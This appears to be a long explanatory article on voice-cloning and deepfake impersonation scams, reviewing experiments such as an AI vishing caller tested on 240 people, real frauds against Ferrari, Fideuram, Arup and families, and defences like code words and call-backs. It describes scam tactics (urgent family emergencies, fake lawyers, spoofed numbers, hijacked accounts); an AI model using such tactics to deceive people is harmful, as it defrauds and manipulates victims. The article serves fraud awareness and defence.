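The clone was poor by today's standards. In the survey, which used the same software, only 17% of answers accepted a clone of an unfamiliar speaker as the same person, and half rejected it outright. Clones were easier to detect in the survey in one respect, because people could compare each one with a real recording. Half of the interviewed students were not familiar with the second interviewer's voice, so they had little to compare the clone with.

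The researchers knew the voice sounded odd and prepared an excuse. In ten of the interviews, the first interviewer said at the start that the other interviewer was unwell and would only speak occasionally. Seven students said afterwards that this had settled any concerns about the voice. One had found it "really kind of worrying" how ill the interviewer sounded.

The other four students heard no excuse. When the researchers revealed the deception, four students said something had seemed off, and Wenger and colleagues write that these were the four who had heard no excuse. The odds of that happening by chance are about one in 1,000. However, the details in the paper don't quite fit this count. It lists four students who were silently suspicious, then quotes a fifth who called the voice "very obviously" fake and a sixth who found it "pretty weird". Since only four students heard no excuse,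 at least two of these six must have heard it. The excuse probably reduced suspicion, but less completely than the paper's main count implies. The students also reported all of these doubts after the reveal, when they may have remembered the voice as stranger than it seemed at the time.

Students gave several reasons for keeping quiet. One said commenting on the voice would have been "quite the insult". Another was reassured by the first interviewer, who was obviously human. The "lawyer" who takes over the phone in a grandparent scam may make a cloned grandson more believable in the same way. One student didn't think the information was sensitive enough to worry about. The invitation had also come through the department's own mailing list and chat channels.

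The second interviewer was the person whose voice the software had copied, so the students were wrong about whether a machine was speaking, but not about who was asking. The experiment can't show whether they would have accepted an impostor posing as a close friend.

### Not noticing, explaining away and staying silent

The students' accounts describe three failures. A person can notice nothing wrong, notice something odd but find an innocent explanation, or suspect a fake and go along with it anyway.

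| Failure | Example from the interviews | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | "I really thought it was you like 100%" | A check that people make even when nothing seems wrong |
| Explaining the oddity away | The speaker had a cold or a bad microphone | Checking the excuse as well as the voice |
| Suspecting but not acting | Mentioning the voice would be rude | A way to check that doesn't accuse anyone |

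These failures can overlap. The student who worried about giving offence also thought the interviewer sounded as if they had a cold. Listening tests mostly measure whether people notice a fake. Someone who hears a strange vowel in a test can answer "fake", but on the phone the same person might blame the line or say nothing.

It is often reasonable to accept a caller's excuse for sounding strange, because most people who sound ill are ill. The mistake is to treat the excuse as an established fact. Suppose a real daughter sounds strange and says she has a cold in one call out of 50, while half of all impostors do the same. That combination is 25 times as likely from an impostor, so hearing it raises the odds of an impostor 25-fold. If those odds were 1 to 1,000 before, they are now 1 to 40. The mother would still usually be right to believe the caller, but she should check before sending money.

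### A familiar voice from a trusted number

*You Creep! It Really Worked! (2025)* describes an experiment much closer to a family-emergency call. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted.

The researchers then looked for common themes in what the participants said and concluded that the familiar voice and trusted number were "highly persuasive" in getting people to do what the caller asked. Both the people who received the calls and those who had lent their voices thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, such as a grandchild's arrest or a car accident.

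The participants saw no immediate defence except a code word that a scammer would find hard to guess. People normally recognise a relative on the phone by the voice and the name on the screen. The call had copied both, so only something else, such as a shared secret, could still expose the caller. But people who have just experienced a convincing scam are unusually alert to the danger, so their support for code words doesn't show that they would remember to ask for one months later.

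The experiment had 14 participants, but only seven received a call. Even if all seven had complied, the true compliance rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 100%. Seven people are enough to show that the deception is possible and to suggest how people reason about it, but too few to show how often parents would comply or whether relatives are harder to deceive than friends. The calls also combined the voice and the phone number, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

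### People who typed the digits and said they were not convinced

Tu and colleagues varied the phone number and the voice separately, though their calls played a recorded message and did not imitate anyone the recipient knew. In March 2017, they sent each of ten versions of the call to 300 people. They posed as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, or as the invented payroll office, and asked people to press 1 and then type the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud.

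In total, 148 people (4.9%) typed at least one digit. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message live must have been higher. To compare the versions, the researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they typed digits and did not later say the scam had failed to convince them.

| What the researchers changed | People possibly tricked | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
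| Story: IRS or the university's payroll office | 3 of 600 or 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Number: Washington or toll-free | 2 of 300 or 12 of 300 | Yes, but small |
| Name on screen: none or "W-2 Administration" | 21 of 300 or 31 of 300 | No |
| Voice: synthetic or human | 2 of 300 or 6 of 300 | No |

The caller's story made a much bigger difference than spoofed caller ID, although the paper's summary describes caller ID as the key factor. The toll-free number seemed to help the scam, but the effect of showing an official-looking name could have been chance. Most people who explained why the IRS calls had not convinced them said they knew the IRS didn't make calls like that, or already knew about such scams. Two people also mentioned an Indian accent, but knowing how the supposed caller normally behaves seems to have protected more people than anything they heard in the voice.

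Everyone who typed a digit was then told that the call was an experiment and offered a short survey. Of the 72 people who said whether the scam had convinced them, 37 said it had not. Bhatti and colleagues cite Tu's experiment as evidence that people often comply with scam calls even when they are suspicious. The university's own account, *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (ASU News, 2019), also describes most survey respondents as suspicious.

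The evidence that people comply despite suspicion is weaker than it appears. A few people said they had typed false digits, so they had acted on their suspicion. The researchers deliberately didn't record the digits, so nobody can tell how many others did the same. Some people may have believed that four digits were harmless. People who have just learned that a call was a scam can also easily say it never convinced them. Wenger's student who recognised the fake voice and still cooperated is a clearer example, but that student knew about deception studies and had little to lose.

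The university's journalism school identified the calls as a scam in under three hours and later emailed a warning to its staff. When many colleagues receive the same call, they can discuss it with each other, which a parent can't do with family if the caller forbids any contact with them.

### AI callers, with and without warnings

Unlike a recorded message, an AI caller can respond when somebody hesitates. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested ViKing, an AI caller built for vishing (phishing by voice, usually over the phone), on 240 people. The participants played employees of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. The researchers did not tell them that the caller was an AI, and divided them into four groups that received increasingly explicit warnings about scam calls.

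Overall, 52% of the participants disclosed sensitive information. The rate was 77% in the group that received no warning and 33% in the group that received the strongest warning. About two thirds of all participants found the conversation realistic, and those who found it realistic were more likely to disclose.

Warnings clearly reduced disclosure in this experiment, but a third of those given the strongest warning gave the information away. The participants were protecting invented secrets, so they lost nothing by disclosing them, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the percentages directly to real life. The warnings may also have made people warier of every caller rather than better at recognising scams.

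### What people say they would do

Asking people about an imaginary scam is cheaper and safer than staging one. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call and asked whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. The figure was highest, at 36%, for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate a sister in distress.

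These percentages include people who were unsure. The 36% is a rough estimate because each of the 37 versions had only about 110 participants. Everyone assigned to the sister's call heard a ready-made recording and had to imagine that the voice was their own sister's. A real clone of her voice might be more convincing, or they might notice something wrong with it.

The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else they measured, whether or not people thought the voice was AI. So people who recognise an AI voice may still send money if the story is good enough. When the researchers asked who was speaking, people correctly identified human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. The students in Wenger's interviews, who were not asked to judge the voice until the end,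 did not show such widespread suspicion.

Smaller studies also rely on what people say they would do. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques (2026)*, 12 people in Munich pretended their name was Max Mustermann (a German equivalent of John Smith) and said whether they would respond to various messages and calls. People can answer such questions sensibly without having to refuse a caller who is begging for help.

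*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults (2025)* reports on discussions with 37 people aged 70 to 94 who lived in a retirement community in the north-eastern United States. Some doubted that a fake voice could be good enough to deceive them. Many said they already contacted trusted relatives to check suspicious information and would do the same after a deepfake call. Others suggested asking the caller something only the family would know. Some already ignored all unknown callers, but had missed important calls as a result, including urgent medical ones.

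These plans are sensible, but the residents discussed them calmly, after the researchers had explained how the scam works. Some of Wenger's students did research on security or machine learning and presumably could have thought of similar checks, but none of them appeared to doubt the interviewer's voice during the call.

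## Reports of real attempts that were caught or succeeded

Researchers can't put people's savings at risk in an experiment, so the best evidence of what people do when large sums are at stake comes from real frauds. Journalists and police usually reconstruct these frauds largely from what the target remembered.

### A book title and a question about missiles

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reconstructed the episode for Bloomberg using the messages and unnamed people who knew about it. The messages mentioned a big acquisition, asked for "utmost discretion" and told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement. They came from an unfamiliar number, and the profile picture showed Vigna but was not his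 usual one.

The impostor then spoke to the executive by phone, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another number because the matter was confidential. He also said the deal might run into trouble over China and needed a currency hedge (a transaction that protects against exchange-rate changes). This request made the executive suspicious, and he began to notice that the caller's intonation was slightly mechanical. The executive apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly, and Ferrari lost nothing.

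The executive avoided the embarrassment that kept some of Wenger's students quiet by presenting the question as a routine check rather than an accusation. The question was good because the recommendation was recent and probably known to few people. But if Vigna had made the recommendation by email, an impostor with access to his mailbox could have looked up the title.

Two months later Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with a man who appeared to be Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. The impostor had arranged the call by email, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Cardin had met the real Kuleba. SecurityWeek quotes a notice from the Senate's security office, which found that the man looked and sounded as Kuleba had in past encounters.

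Cardin grew suspicious when the man asked about the coming American election, which was out of character for Kuleba. The man also pressed him to say whether he supported long-range missile strikes on Russian territory. Cardin ended the call, and his office alerted the authorities. Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible. If so, they probably wanted an embarrassing answer, not money.

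### One story told to several tycoons

In early 2025, fraudsters in Italy posed as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff, and asked several very rich people for money to free journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reports that Massimo Moratti, a 79-year-old oil magnate, paid about €1 million. The families behind the drug company Menarini and the gunmaker Beretta had not paid when they went to prosecutors. Prosecutors later found almost all of Moratti's money in a Dutch bank account and froze it, according to LaPresse (2025).

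The fashion publication nss magazine explains how some of the other targets escaped. One member of the Menarini family could easily reach Crosetto directly, and her staff became suspicious. The designer Giorgio Armani's office asked for a written request from the ministry, which never arrived. The president of Beretta's holding company knew the minister personally. None of these explanations involves a flaw in the voice. But the caller to Menarini posed as the minister's assistant, so the staff there may never have heard the fake Crosetto, and their escape doesn't show that they would have recognised a clone.

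Wording played a larger part in the 2025 impersonation of Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Someone texted and called elected officials and business executives and, according to Fortune (2025), seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles* cites the Wall Street Journal's report that some recipients believed the texts at first and that the impersonator asked one legislator to list people Trump could pardon.

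Others noticed that the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. The impostor asked one recipient for a cash transfer. Many of the messages had broken grammar and were more formal than Wiles's usual style. Only people who knew how she normally wrote could notice that they were too formal, and an impostor with samples of her messages could have avoided this. If anything, broken grammar is a sign of a human author, as it was in Jakesch's experiments.

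The impostor's questions about Trump exposed gaps in their knowledge without anyone having to test for them. An impostor who wants information has to ask for it, and each question gives the target a chance to notice that the real person would already know the answer. An impostor who only wants money can avoid this risk.

### Frauds that the targets did not recognise

Wen Wei Po's *騎劫WhatsApp帳戶騙案｜男子遭假父親呃千萬元存款* (2026) reports a fraud that Hong Kong police described in July 2026. An impostor took over a father's WhatsApp account, so the messages to the man's son came from the right contact. In a voice message, the impostor said he urgently needed HK$1 million to transfer to a friend. The son thought both the voice and the manner of speaking were extremely like his father's, and he paid.

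The impostor then asked for another HK$2 million for the friend. More requests followed, with new excuses and several bank accounts. When the son said his savings were gone, the impostor stopped replying. The son had lost over HK$10 million (about US$1.3 million) and didn't know anything was wrong until police contacted him.

A written question might not have exposed the fraud, because the impostor controlled the account and could have searched any old messages there for the answer. The police advise people to phone the person who seems to be asking for money.

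il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) summarises a Corriere della Sera investigation into a much larger fraud, against the Italian bank Fideuram. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the bank's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent transfers to secure a deal abroad. Someone then called Molesini in what he recognised as the voice of Paolo Nastasi, a prominent lawyer he knew. Emails that seemed to come from Nastasi's firm supplied the account details.

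On Molesini's instructions, the finance director sent about €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong. The bank's internal controls eventually raised the alarm. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon, intercepted another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, but at least €36 million is still missing.

The same fraudsters were behind the message, the call and the emails, which seemed to confirm one another. A similar trick had worked on a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong in early 2024. According to Arshad, he suspected phishing but changed his mind when he joined a video call where everyone he saw was a fake that looked and sounded like a colleague. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) puts the loss at HK$200 million, in 15 transfers.

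In a family case from June 2026, the target unknowingly gave the impostor a name to use. Foran (2026), in *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam*, interviewed a Canadian father, Neil, who said the caller sounded exactly like his son. According to 华侨网's *安省男子接到”儿子”电话，6000元没了！声音竟一模一样* (2026), a Chinese-language version of the story, the caller asked whether Neil knew who was speaking, Neil said it was Brian, and the caller agreed. The caller said he had been in a serious accident, and a supposed lawyer came on the line to ask for $6,000 in bail. Neil gave the cash to an Uber driver. The next day he rang his son to ask about the meeting with the lawyer, and his son asked, "What lawyer?"

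### What exposed the impostors

The cases can be sorted by the cue that did most to expose the impostor, though several belong in more than one row.

| Cue | Where it mattered | Before or after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Failed knowledge question | Ferrari | Before |
| Uncharacteristic wording or topics | Cardin, Wiles | Cardin was not asked for money; unclear for Wiles |
| Implausible request | Ferrari, Wiles | Before at Ferrari; unclear for Wiles |
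| Access to the real person or office | Menarini, Armani, Beretta | Before |
| Contact with the real person | Neil, Del Mastro | After |
| Action by a bank or the police | Fideuram, the Hong Kong son | After |

Neither an unusual channel nor sound was decisive in any of these cases. The caller contacted Ferrari's executive from an unfamiliar number but had an explanation for it. The Hong Kong messages came from the right account. The Ferrari executive did hear something odd once he was suspicious.

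TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* (2026) quotes an unverified social media post about a man who got a call from someone posing as his wife. The caller said she had forgotten her wallet and needed his credit card to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives a Tesla, which doesn't use petrol. He noticed an odd rhythm in the voice but thought he would have believed the caller if his wife had been out and the request had been for something else.

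Contacting the real person gave the clearest answer, but Neil and Del Mastro made their calls too late to save the money. Neil was not calling to check the story. A phone call can expose this kind of fraud in a minute, but it is hard to get people to make one before they pay.

### Where AI was confirmed and where people presumed it

In most of these cases, the public evidence of AI use is someone's statement, not an analysis of a recording. Hong Kong police attributed the Arup fraud to deepfakes. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle* reports that State Department officials told Cardin he had spoken to a deepfake, while Stars and Stripes describes the use of AI only as probable. In the Fideuram case, il Giornale treats the cloned voice as established. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its account of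 the fraud, and Lepido does the same for the Ferrari case.

The evidence that fraudsters used AI is weaker in other cases. ANSA writes that the Crosetto fraudsters "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice. In the Hong Kong father's case, police warned only that such fraudsters may use AI to fake a familiar voice, but TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* stated that the criminals had used it. The voice messages may still be on the son's phone, so somebody could in principle test them, whereas most phone calls leave no recording.

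In Neil's case, a young man with a roughly similar voice could have made the call just as effectively without software, especially since Neil supplied the name. When reporters attribute cases like this to AI, they make voice clones seem more successful than the evidence justifies.

In a December 2025 notice, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior American officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since at least 2023.

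### Closeness and exposure to fraud

Several targets knew the impersonated person, but not closely. Cardin had met Kuleba, and Molesini knew the lawyer. In 2025 a Hong Kong merchant lost HK$145 million to criminals who imitated the voice of a company's financial manager, according to Lo in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used*.

Zhang, Xian and Schaub (2025), in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, suggest that people are most exposed when the person being impersonated is someone they know but aren't close to, such as a former classmate, a distant relative or a co-worker. They surveyed 336 people to find some who had encountered deepfake fraud, directly or through someone they knew, and interviewed seven. One woman immediately recognised a fake video of her sister because the mannerisms were wrong. Another participant heard from a supposed former classmate whose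 use of a nickname "made it feel personal".

Their explanation is that closeness has two opposite effects. People who know someone well are more likely to notice a bad imitation, but they are also more willing to send that person money. The risk depends on both:

chance of losing money = chance of being deceived × chance of paying if deceived

Invented figures show how the risk could be highest in the middle.

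| Person impersonated | Chance of being deceived | Chance of paying if deceived | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-stranger | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Former classmate | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Sister | 10% | 80% | 8% |

If a better imitation deceived 40% of people about their own sister, the last figure would rise to 32%, and sisters would become the greatest risk. The middle peak therefore depends on close relatives being hard to imitate convincingly. The Hong Kong son, Neil and Del Mastro were deceived by imitations of a parent or child. But criminals choose such relationships because relatives are willing to pay, so these cases don't show that people are easier to deceive about relatives than about acquaintances.

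Seven interviews are also too few to compare degrees of closeness. The support for the middle peak comes partly from one participant's guess that an acquaintance's less close friends would have believed a fake video of her. Zhang and colleagues recruited mostly younger, educated people and did not technically verify any of the accounts. In one account, a participant refused to believe a friend who said a suspicious video was a deepfake, and the friendship ended. Nobody can tell which of them was right without examining the video.

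The interviews also suggest that people rely more on whether a message is plausible than on proof that it is real. Participants overlooked flaws in sound or picture if a message suited the relationship and seemed emotionally appropriate. The larger cases fit this description. A father might well want to help a friend, and a son might well need bail after an accident, though an unexplained currency hedge is stranger.

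However, a plausible request is weak evidence of identity, because an impostor can choose a believable story. If a real father and a competent impostor are about equally likely to send such a request, it should hardly change the son's mind about who is asking. An implausible request is stronger evidence, but a careful impostor won't make one.

### Why published cases give no success rate

People hear about an attempt only if it is discovered and made public. The Hong Kong son still had not discovered the fraud after losing everything. Prosecutors in the Crosetto case said other victims may have paid, according to ANSA.

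Organisations also have more reason to publicise a fraud they stopped than one that succeeded. The press reported the failed attempt on Ferrari within weeks, while Fideuram's loss took seven months to emerge. When Molesini left the bank in March, it cited personal reasons. He is not under investigation. After the story came out, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported two more bank frauds, of €24 million and €2 million.

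Uneven press coverage can distort the apparent success rate in either direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a true rate of 10%. If the press learns about one in ten successes and one in 100 failures, it reports ten successes and nine failures, an apparent success rate of 53%. If victims hide their losses, so that the press learns about one in 50 successes but one in 20 failures, it reports two successes and 45 failures, an apparent rate of 4%.

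Newspapers also prefer to report large losses. Hong Kong police received more than 150 reports of hijacked WhatsApp accounts in two weeks, with total losses of over HK$26 million. The son who lost HK$10 million accounted for nearly 40% of that, and the other cases averaged about HK$110,000.

The same problem affects the evidence about cues. The Ferrari question is famous because the caller failed it. If an impostor with access to stolen email had named the right book, the executive might have arranged the hedge, and Ferrari might have kept quiet about the loss. Measuring how reliable knowledge questions are requires counting the impostors who answered correctly and the real people who forgot the answer, as well as the impostors who were caught.

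People also reconstruct their reasons afterwards. In Lepido's account, the strange request made the Ferrari executive suspicious before he noticed the mechanical intonation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* attributes his doubts to inconsistencies in tone during a follow-up call. The first version suggests that context made him listen more closely, and the second that he recognized the fake by its sound. Cardin said it became clear "immediately" that the man was not Kuleba, but his aides described a suspicion that grew out of the questions. Victims also have reason to misremember how convincing a voice was, since it's easier to admit losing money to a perfect copy of a son's voice than to a poor one.

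A single reliable case can still show that something is possible. If the Fideuram account is accurate, for example, a man can recognise the voice of a lawyer he knows and be wrong about who is speaking. Estimating how often this happens would require counting all such calls, including those the targets never recognised as fraud or never mentioned to anyone.

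## Family code words, questions and call-backs

The Ferrari executive had to invent a check in the middle of a call, and Neil, the Canadian father, rang his son a day after handing over the cash. Families can instead decide in advance to confirm who is calling by using a code word, asking about shared history, or hanging up and ringing the person back. Nobody has to judge whether the voice is synthetic, so these checks also work against human impostors.

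### How each check works

To set up a code word, Tom and his sister Nina meet and choose a phrase that neither would say by chance, such as "purple ladder". They also agree that the caller has to say it. When someone who sounds like Nina calls with a crisis, Tom asks for the code word without saying it first or giving hints.

Families don't need to ask for the code word on every call. *The secret codewords that scammers hate* (Germain, 2026) quotes an expert who wouldn't ask for it if a spouse called about picking up milk, but would if the spouse reported an accident and needed a money transfer. It makes sense to ask whenever a caller unexpectedly requests money, passwords or secrecy, even if the voice sounds perfect.

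If the caller knows the code word, Tom can be fairly confident that it is Nina, though he still has to decide whether to lend her the money. If the caller gets it wrong or claims to have forgotten it, he should hang up and call Nina rather than invite more guesses. The caller could still be Nina, because people do forget code words.

A knowledge question needs no preparation. Tom asks about something Nina would remember, few other people know and neither of them has written down. The question should be open, because an impostor has an even chance of guessing the answer to "Was it red wine you spilled on my sofa?" *Question EVERYTHING*, from the Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees an English police force, recommends asking for exact details of a shared memory and never prompting the caller with personal information. If the caller answers wrongly or says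 there's no time for questions, Tom again hangs up and calls Nina.

In a call-back, the person who gets a suspicious call hangs up, dials the number they already have for the relative who supposedly needs help, and asks if it's true. Neither of them has to remember a secret. A call-back also works when the caller claims to be a lawyer or police officer, who wouldn't be expected to know a family code word. *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*, published by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, advises people to hang up even if the caller begs them to stay on the line.

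Checking the story is harder if Nina doesn't pick up. Tom can try her partner, her flatmate or her office, and if the caller mentioned a hospital or police station, he can look up its number himself. He doesn't send money until someone confirms the story. This could delay help in a real emergency, but if the police are holding Nina, he can still help her an hour later.

Some callers threaten violence if the target hangs up. Germain reports that in September 2025, Elizabeth Benz of Buffalo, New York, heard what she thought was her 16-year-old son, John, sobbing that a friend was dead. A man then spent 20 minutes threatening to kill John too unless she brought $7,500 to a supermarket car park. John's brother reached him in time and found him safe at a football game. Someone who is afraid to hang up can ask another person to call the relative, which may be why Del Mastro's caller asked whether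 anyone was with her.

### What officials and banks recommend

The FBI advised people to "create a secret word or phrase with your family" in its December 2024 public notice, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*. It gave the idea one line and did not explain who should ask for the word, when to ask, or what to do if the answer is wrong. On call-backs, the FBI discussed organisations, advising people to hang up, look up the bank's contact details and call it directly. The notice also advised listening to tone and word choice, which the FBI repeated in July 2026.

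The National Cybersecurity Alliance tells families to avoid birthdays and pet names when choosing a safe word, to use different words for different groups, and to practise using them. It suggests a personal question as a second check. It also suggests switching to a video call, reasoning that a scammer is less likely to have a fake video as well as a cloned voice, but says to ask for the safe word even then. The Arup fraud, in which every colleague on a video call was fake, makes asking for the safe word look much sounder than relying on video.

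In Australia, data experts at CSIRO, the national science agency, also recommend a safe word (*You need a safe word CSIRO data experts say to avoid scammers*, Cosmos). Commonwealth Bank recommends both a safe word and a call to the relative's usual number.

STV News' *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* warns that someone could compromise a safe word. It also cites Take Five, a British anti-fraud campaign that urges people to pause and consider whether a request could be a scam. Neither the FBI nor the National Cybersecurity Alliance cites a test of its recommendations.

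### How many families have a code word

In a Commonwealth Bank survey of 1,988 Australians in September 2025, 74% agreed they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, but only 20% said they had (*How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?*, 2026). The share who could use one is probably lower, because the bank didn't check whether respondents and their relatives still remembered the word.

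Many respondents without a safe word may never have discussed AI-generated scams with relatives or friends, since 67% of all respondents in the same survey had not. If everyone with a safe word was among the 33% who had, about 60% of that group had one. But some code words are older than voice cloning. An editor at Scientific American has used the same one since elementary school, when her parents wanted to stop a stranger from picking her up by claiming they had sent him.

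A British survey that Starling Bank commissioned for its Safe Phrases campaign often appears beside advice on code words. Mortar Research questioned 3,010 adults in August 2024. CNN (2024) reports that 46% did not know voice-cloning scams existed, and that 8% would send a friend or relative as much money as requested even if the call seemed strange. According to STV News, 28% believed a voice-cloning scam might have targeted them in the past year. That figure reflects people's suspicions, because they couldn't know how the caller had produced the voice. These published results don't include how many people already had a safe phrase.

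### What older people and blind people already do

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* reports on six focus groups that LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held in February and March 2025 with 37 retirement-community residents aged 70 to 94. Many said they and their families had already created code words, though the researchers don't give a count. People who volunteer to discuss online safety may also be more careful than their neighbours.

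One woman described a recent call in which she asked the caller's name and he replied, "grandma, you don't know my name?" When she told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up.

Her question worked because she refused to supply a name, whereas Neil had guessed that his caller was Brian and the caller had agreed. But it was a weak test, because a caller who had read the family's social media pages could have named a grandson, and one who had cloned a grandson's voice would presumably know whose it was. The man she caught was probably ringing many grandmothers and relying on each to provide a name.

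Another resident said she would ask who else in the family knew about the emergency and then call that person. This gives her someone to call if the grandson doesn't answer. An impostor might say that nobody else knows and beg her to keep it secret, but that would also be a warning sign. Some residents pointed out that contacting family wouldn't help if they couldn't reach anyone immediately.

One resident's grandson had given them a simpler rule, which was not to answer unknown calls because anyone with something important to say would leave a message. This gives people time to think, but a cloned voice can also leave a message, and a spoofed number wouldn't look unknown.

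Code words may be especially useful to people who can't check a face on a video call. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision Americans about proving their identity to government services. One woman knew older people who had received fake family-emergency calls, including a neighbour who lost $15,000. Her family then agreed on code words to confirm that a distress call was genuine. The paper mentions no other participant's family doing this, so the interviews don't show how common the practice is. Another participant had heard AI copies of voices and couldn't tell them from real ones. Several relied on the telephone as the most accessible way to deal with officials, so they can't easily avoid calls to protect themselves from voice cloning.

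### Lessons from account security questions

There is little data on how well families remember code words or answer one another's questions. But websites have long used personal questions to verify people who forget their passwords, and researchers have measured how often account owners remember their answers and how often other people guess them.

Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the secret questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used by asking participants' acquaintances to guess their answers. Acquaintances whom participants wouldn't have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. Memex's *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* reports that trusted acquaintances guessed 28% and that the study involved 130 people. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

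Some questions had such predictable answers that a stranger could guess them. Schechter and colleagues found that 13% of answers could be guessed within five attempts by trying other participants' most popular answers. They attribute part of this to the participants living in the same area.

In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) analysed hundreds of millions of Google users' answers to security questions to measure how guessable they were, and about 11 million account recovery attempts to measure how well people remembered them. Among English-speaking users in the United States, 40% couldn't recall their answer when they needed it. Some failed attempts may have come from hijackers, which would make the owners' memory look worse than it was.

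Users often forgot even simple answers to security questions. PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break* reports that users correctly answered "Favorite food?" 74% of the time after one month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. The answer was also easy to guess. Two of the researchers, Bursztein and Caron (2015), wrote in a summary in *New Research* that an attacker who guessed "pizza" would be right on the first try for 19.7% of English-speaking users.

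Bursztein and Caron also calculated what would happen if Google asked two questions together. Their figures give a likelihood ratio for each result, which compares how likely the owner and an attacker are to get that result.

| Question | Owner remembers | Attacker succeeds within ten guesses | Likelihood ratio if the answer is right | Likelihood ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 11 | 0.23 |
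| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 5 | 0.30 |
| Both, with either mistake counted as a failure | 59% | 1% | 59 | 0.41 |

Two right answers are much stronger evidence than one that the person is the owner. But the owner is more likely to miss at least one question when asked two, so a failure is weaker evidence of an attacker. A wrong city of birth multiplies the odds of an attacker by about 4.4, while missing either question in the pair multiplies them by only about 2.4. If Tom asks Nina three or four questions and she misses one, he has learned little and might as well call her back.

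Both studies found that easily remembered answers tend to be easy to guess. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it was "next to impossible" to find questions that are both secure and memorable. Dark Reading's *Study* quotes Schechter's team as concluding that people choose hard questions less often and remember the answers less well.

Families can partly escape this problem. Tom can choose a question just for Nina, about something that happened last weekend, whereas a website needs one that suits millions of people and has to store the answer months before anyone needs it. He can also accept an approximate answer, such as "that horrible cherry stuff" for what she spilled, while Google's users could fail by writing a phone number in a different format. If the real Nina fails, she only has to answer her phone, but a website's user could lose access to an account.

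A phone impostor also gets fewer guesses. The attacker in the table has ten attempts, but Tom should allow a caller only one. However, an impostor who targets Tom and Nina can research them more closely than someone guessing the answers of a million strangers can. *When the Password Doesn't Work (2016)* describes how an intruder got into the email account of Sarah Palin, the US vice-presidential candidate, in 2008. One of her security questions asked where she had met her husband, and the intruder correctly guessed "Wasilla High School" with help from public information. A married couple might well consider that a good question about their shared history.

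The studies don't measure how well people remember a code word they chose together and practised, but they suggest that a family shouldn't assume everyone will still remember one after a year without practice.

### Forgetting the word or forgetting to ask

If Nina forgets the code word, Tom doubts his real sister until he calls her back, but if he forgets to ask for it, an impostor gets through. Remembering the word is easier for Tom, because he only has to recognise it when he hears it, while Nina has to recall it, possibly after a car crash.

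Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the Barrington experiments, told Scientific American that he liked code words as long as people had "the clarity of mind to remember to ask". He and his wife occasionally quiz each other on theirs. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests turning practice into a regular game. Practising is easy, but somebody has to keep organising it, and someone might overhear the word each time. A note beside a grandmother's phone would remind her to ask, but visitors can read the word if the note includes it.

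Practice may not help someone who never suspects the call. LaRubbio and colleagues make this point about code words and family questions, and it applies to most of Wenger's students, who accepted the cloned interviewer without visible hesitation. Suppose 20 families in 100 have a code word, as in the Australian survey, and half the people in those families would remember to ask for it during a frightening call. The word would then protect only ten families in 100, even if no impostor could guess it.

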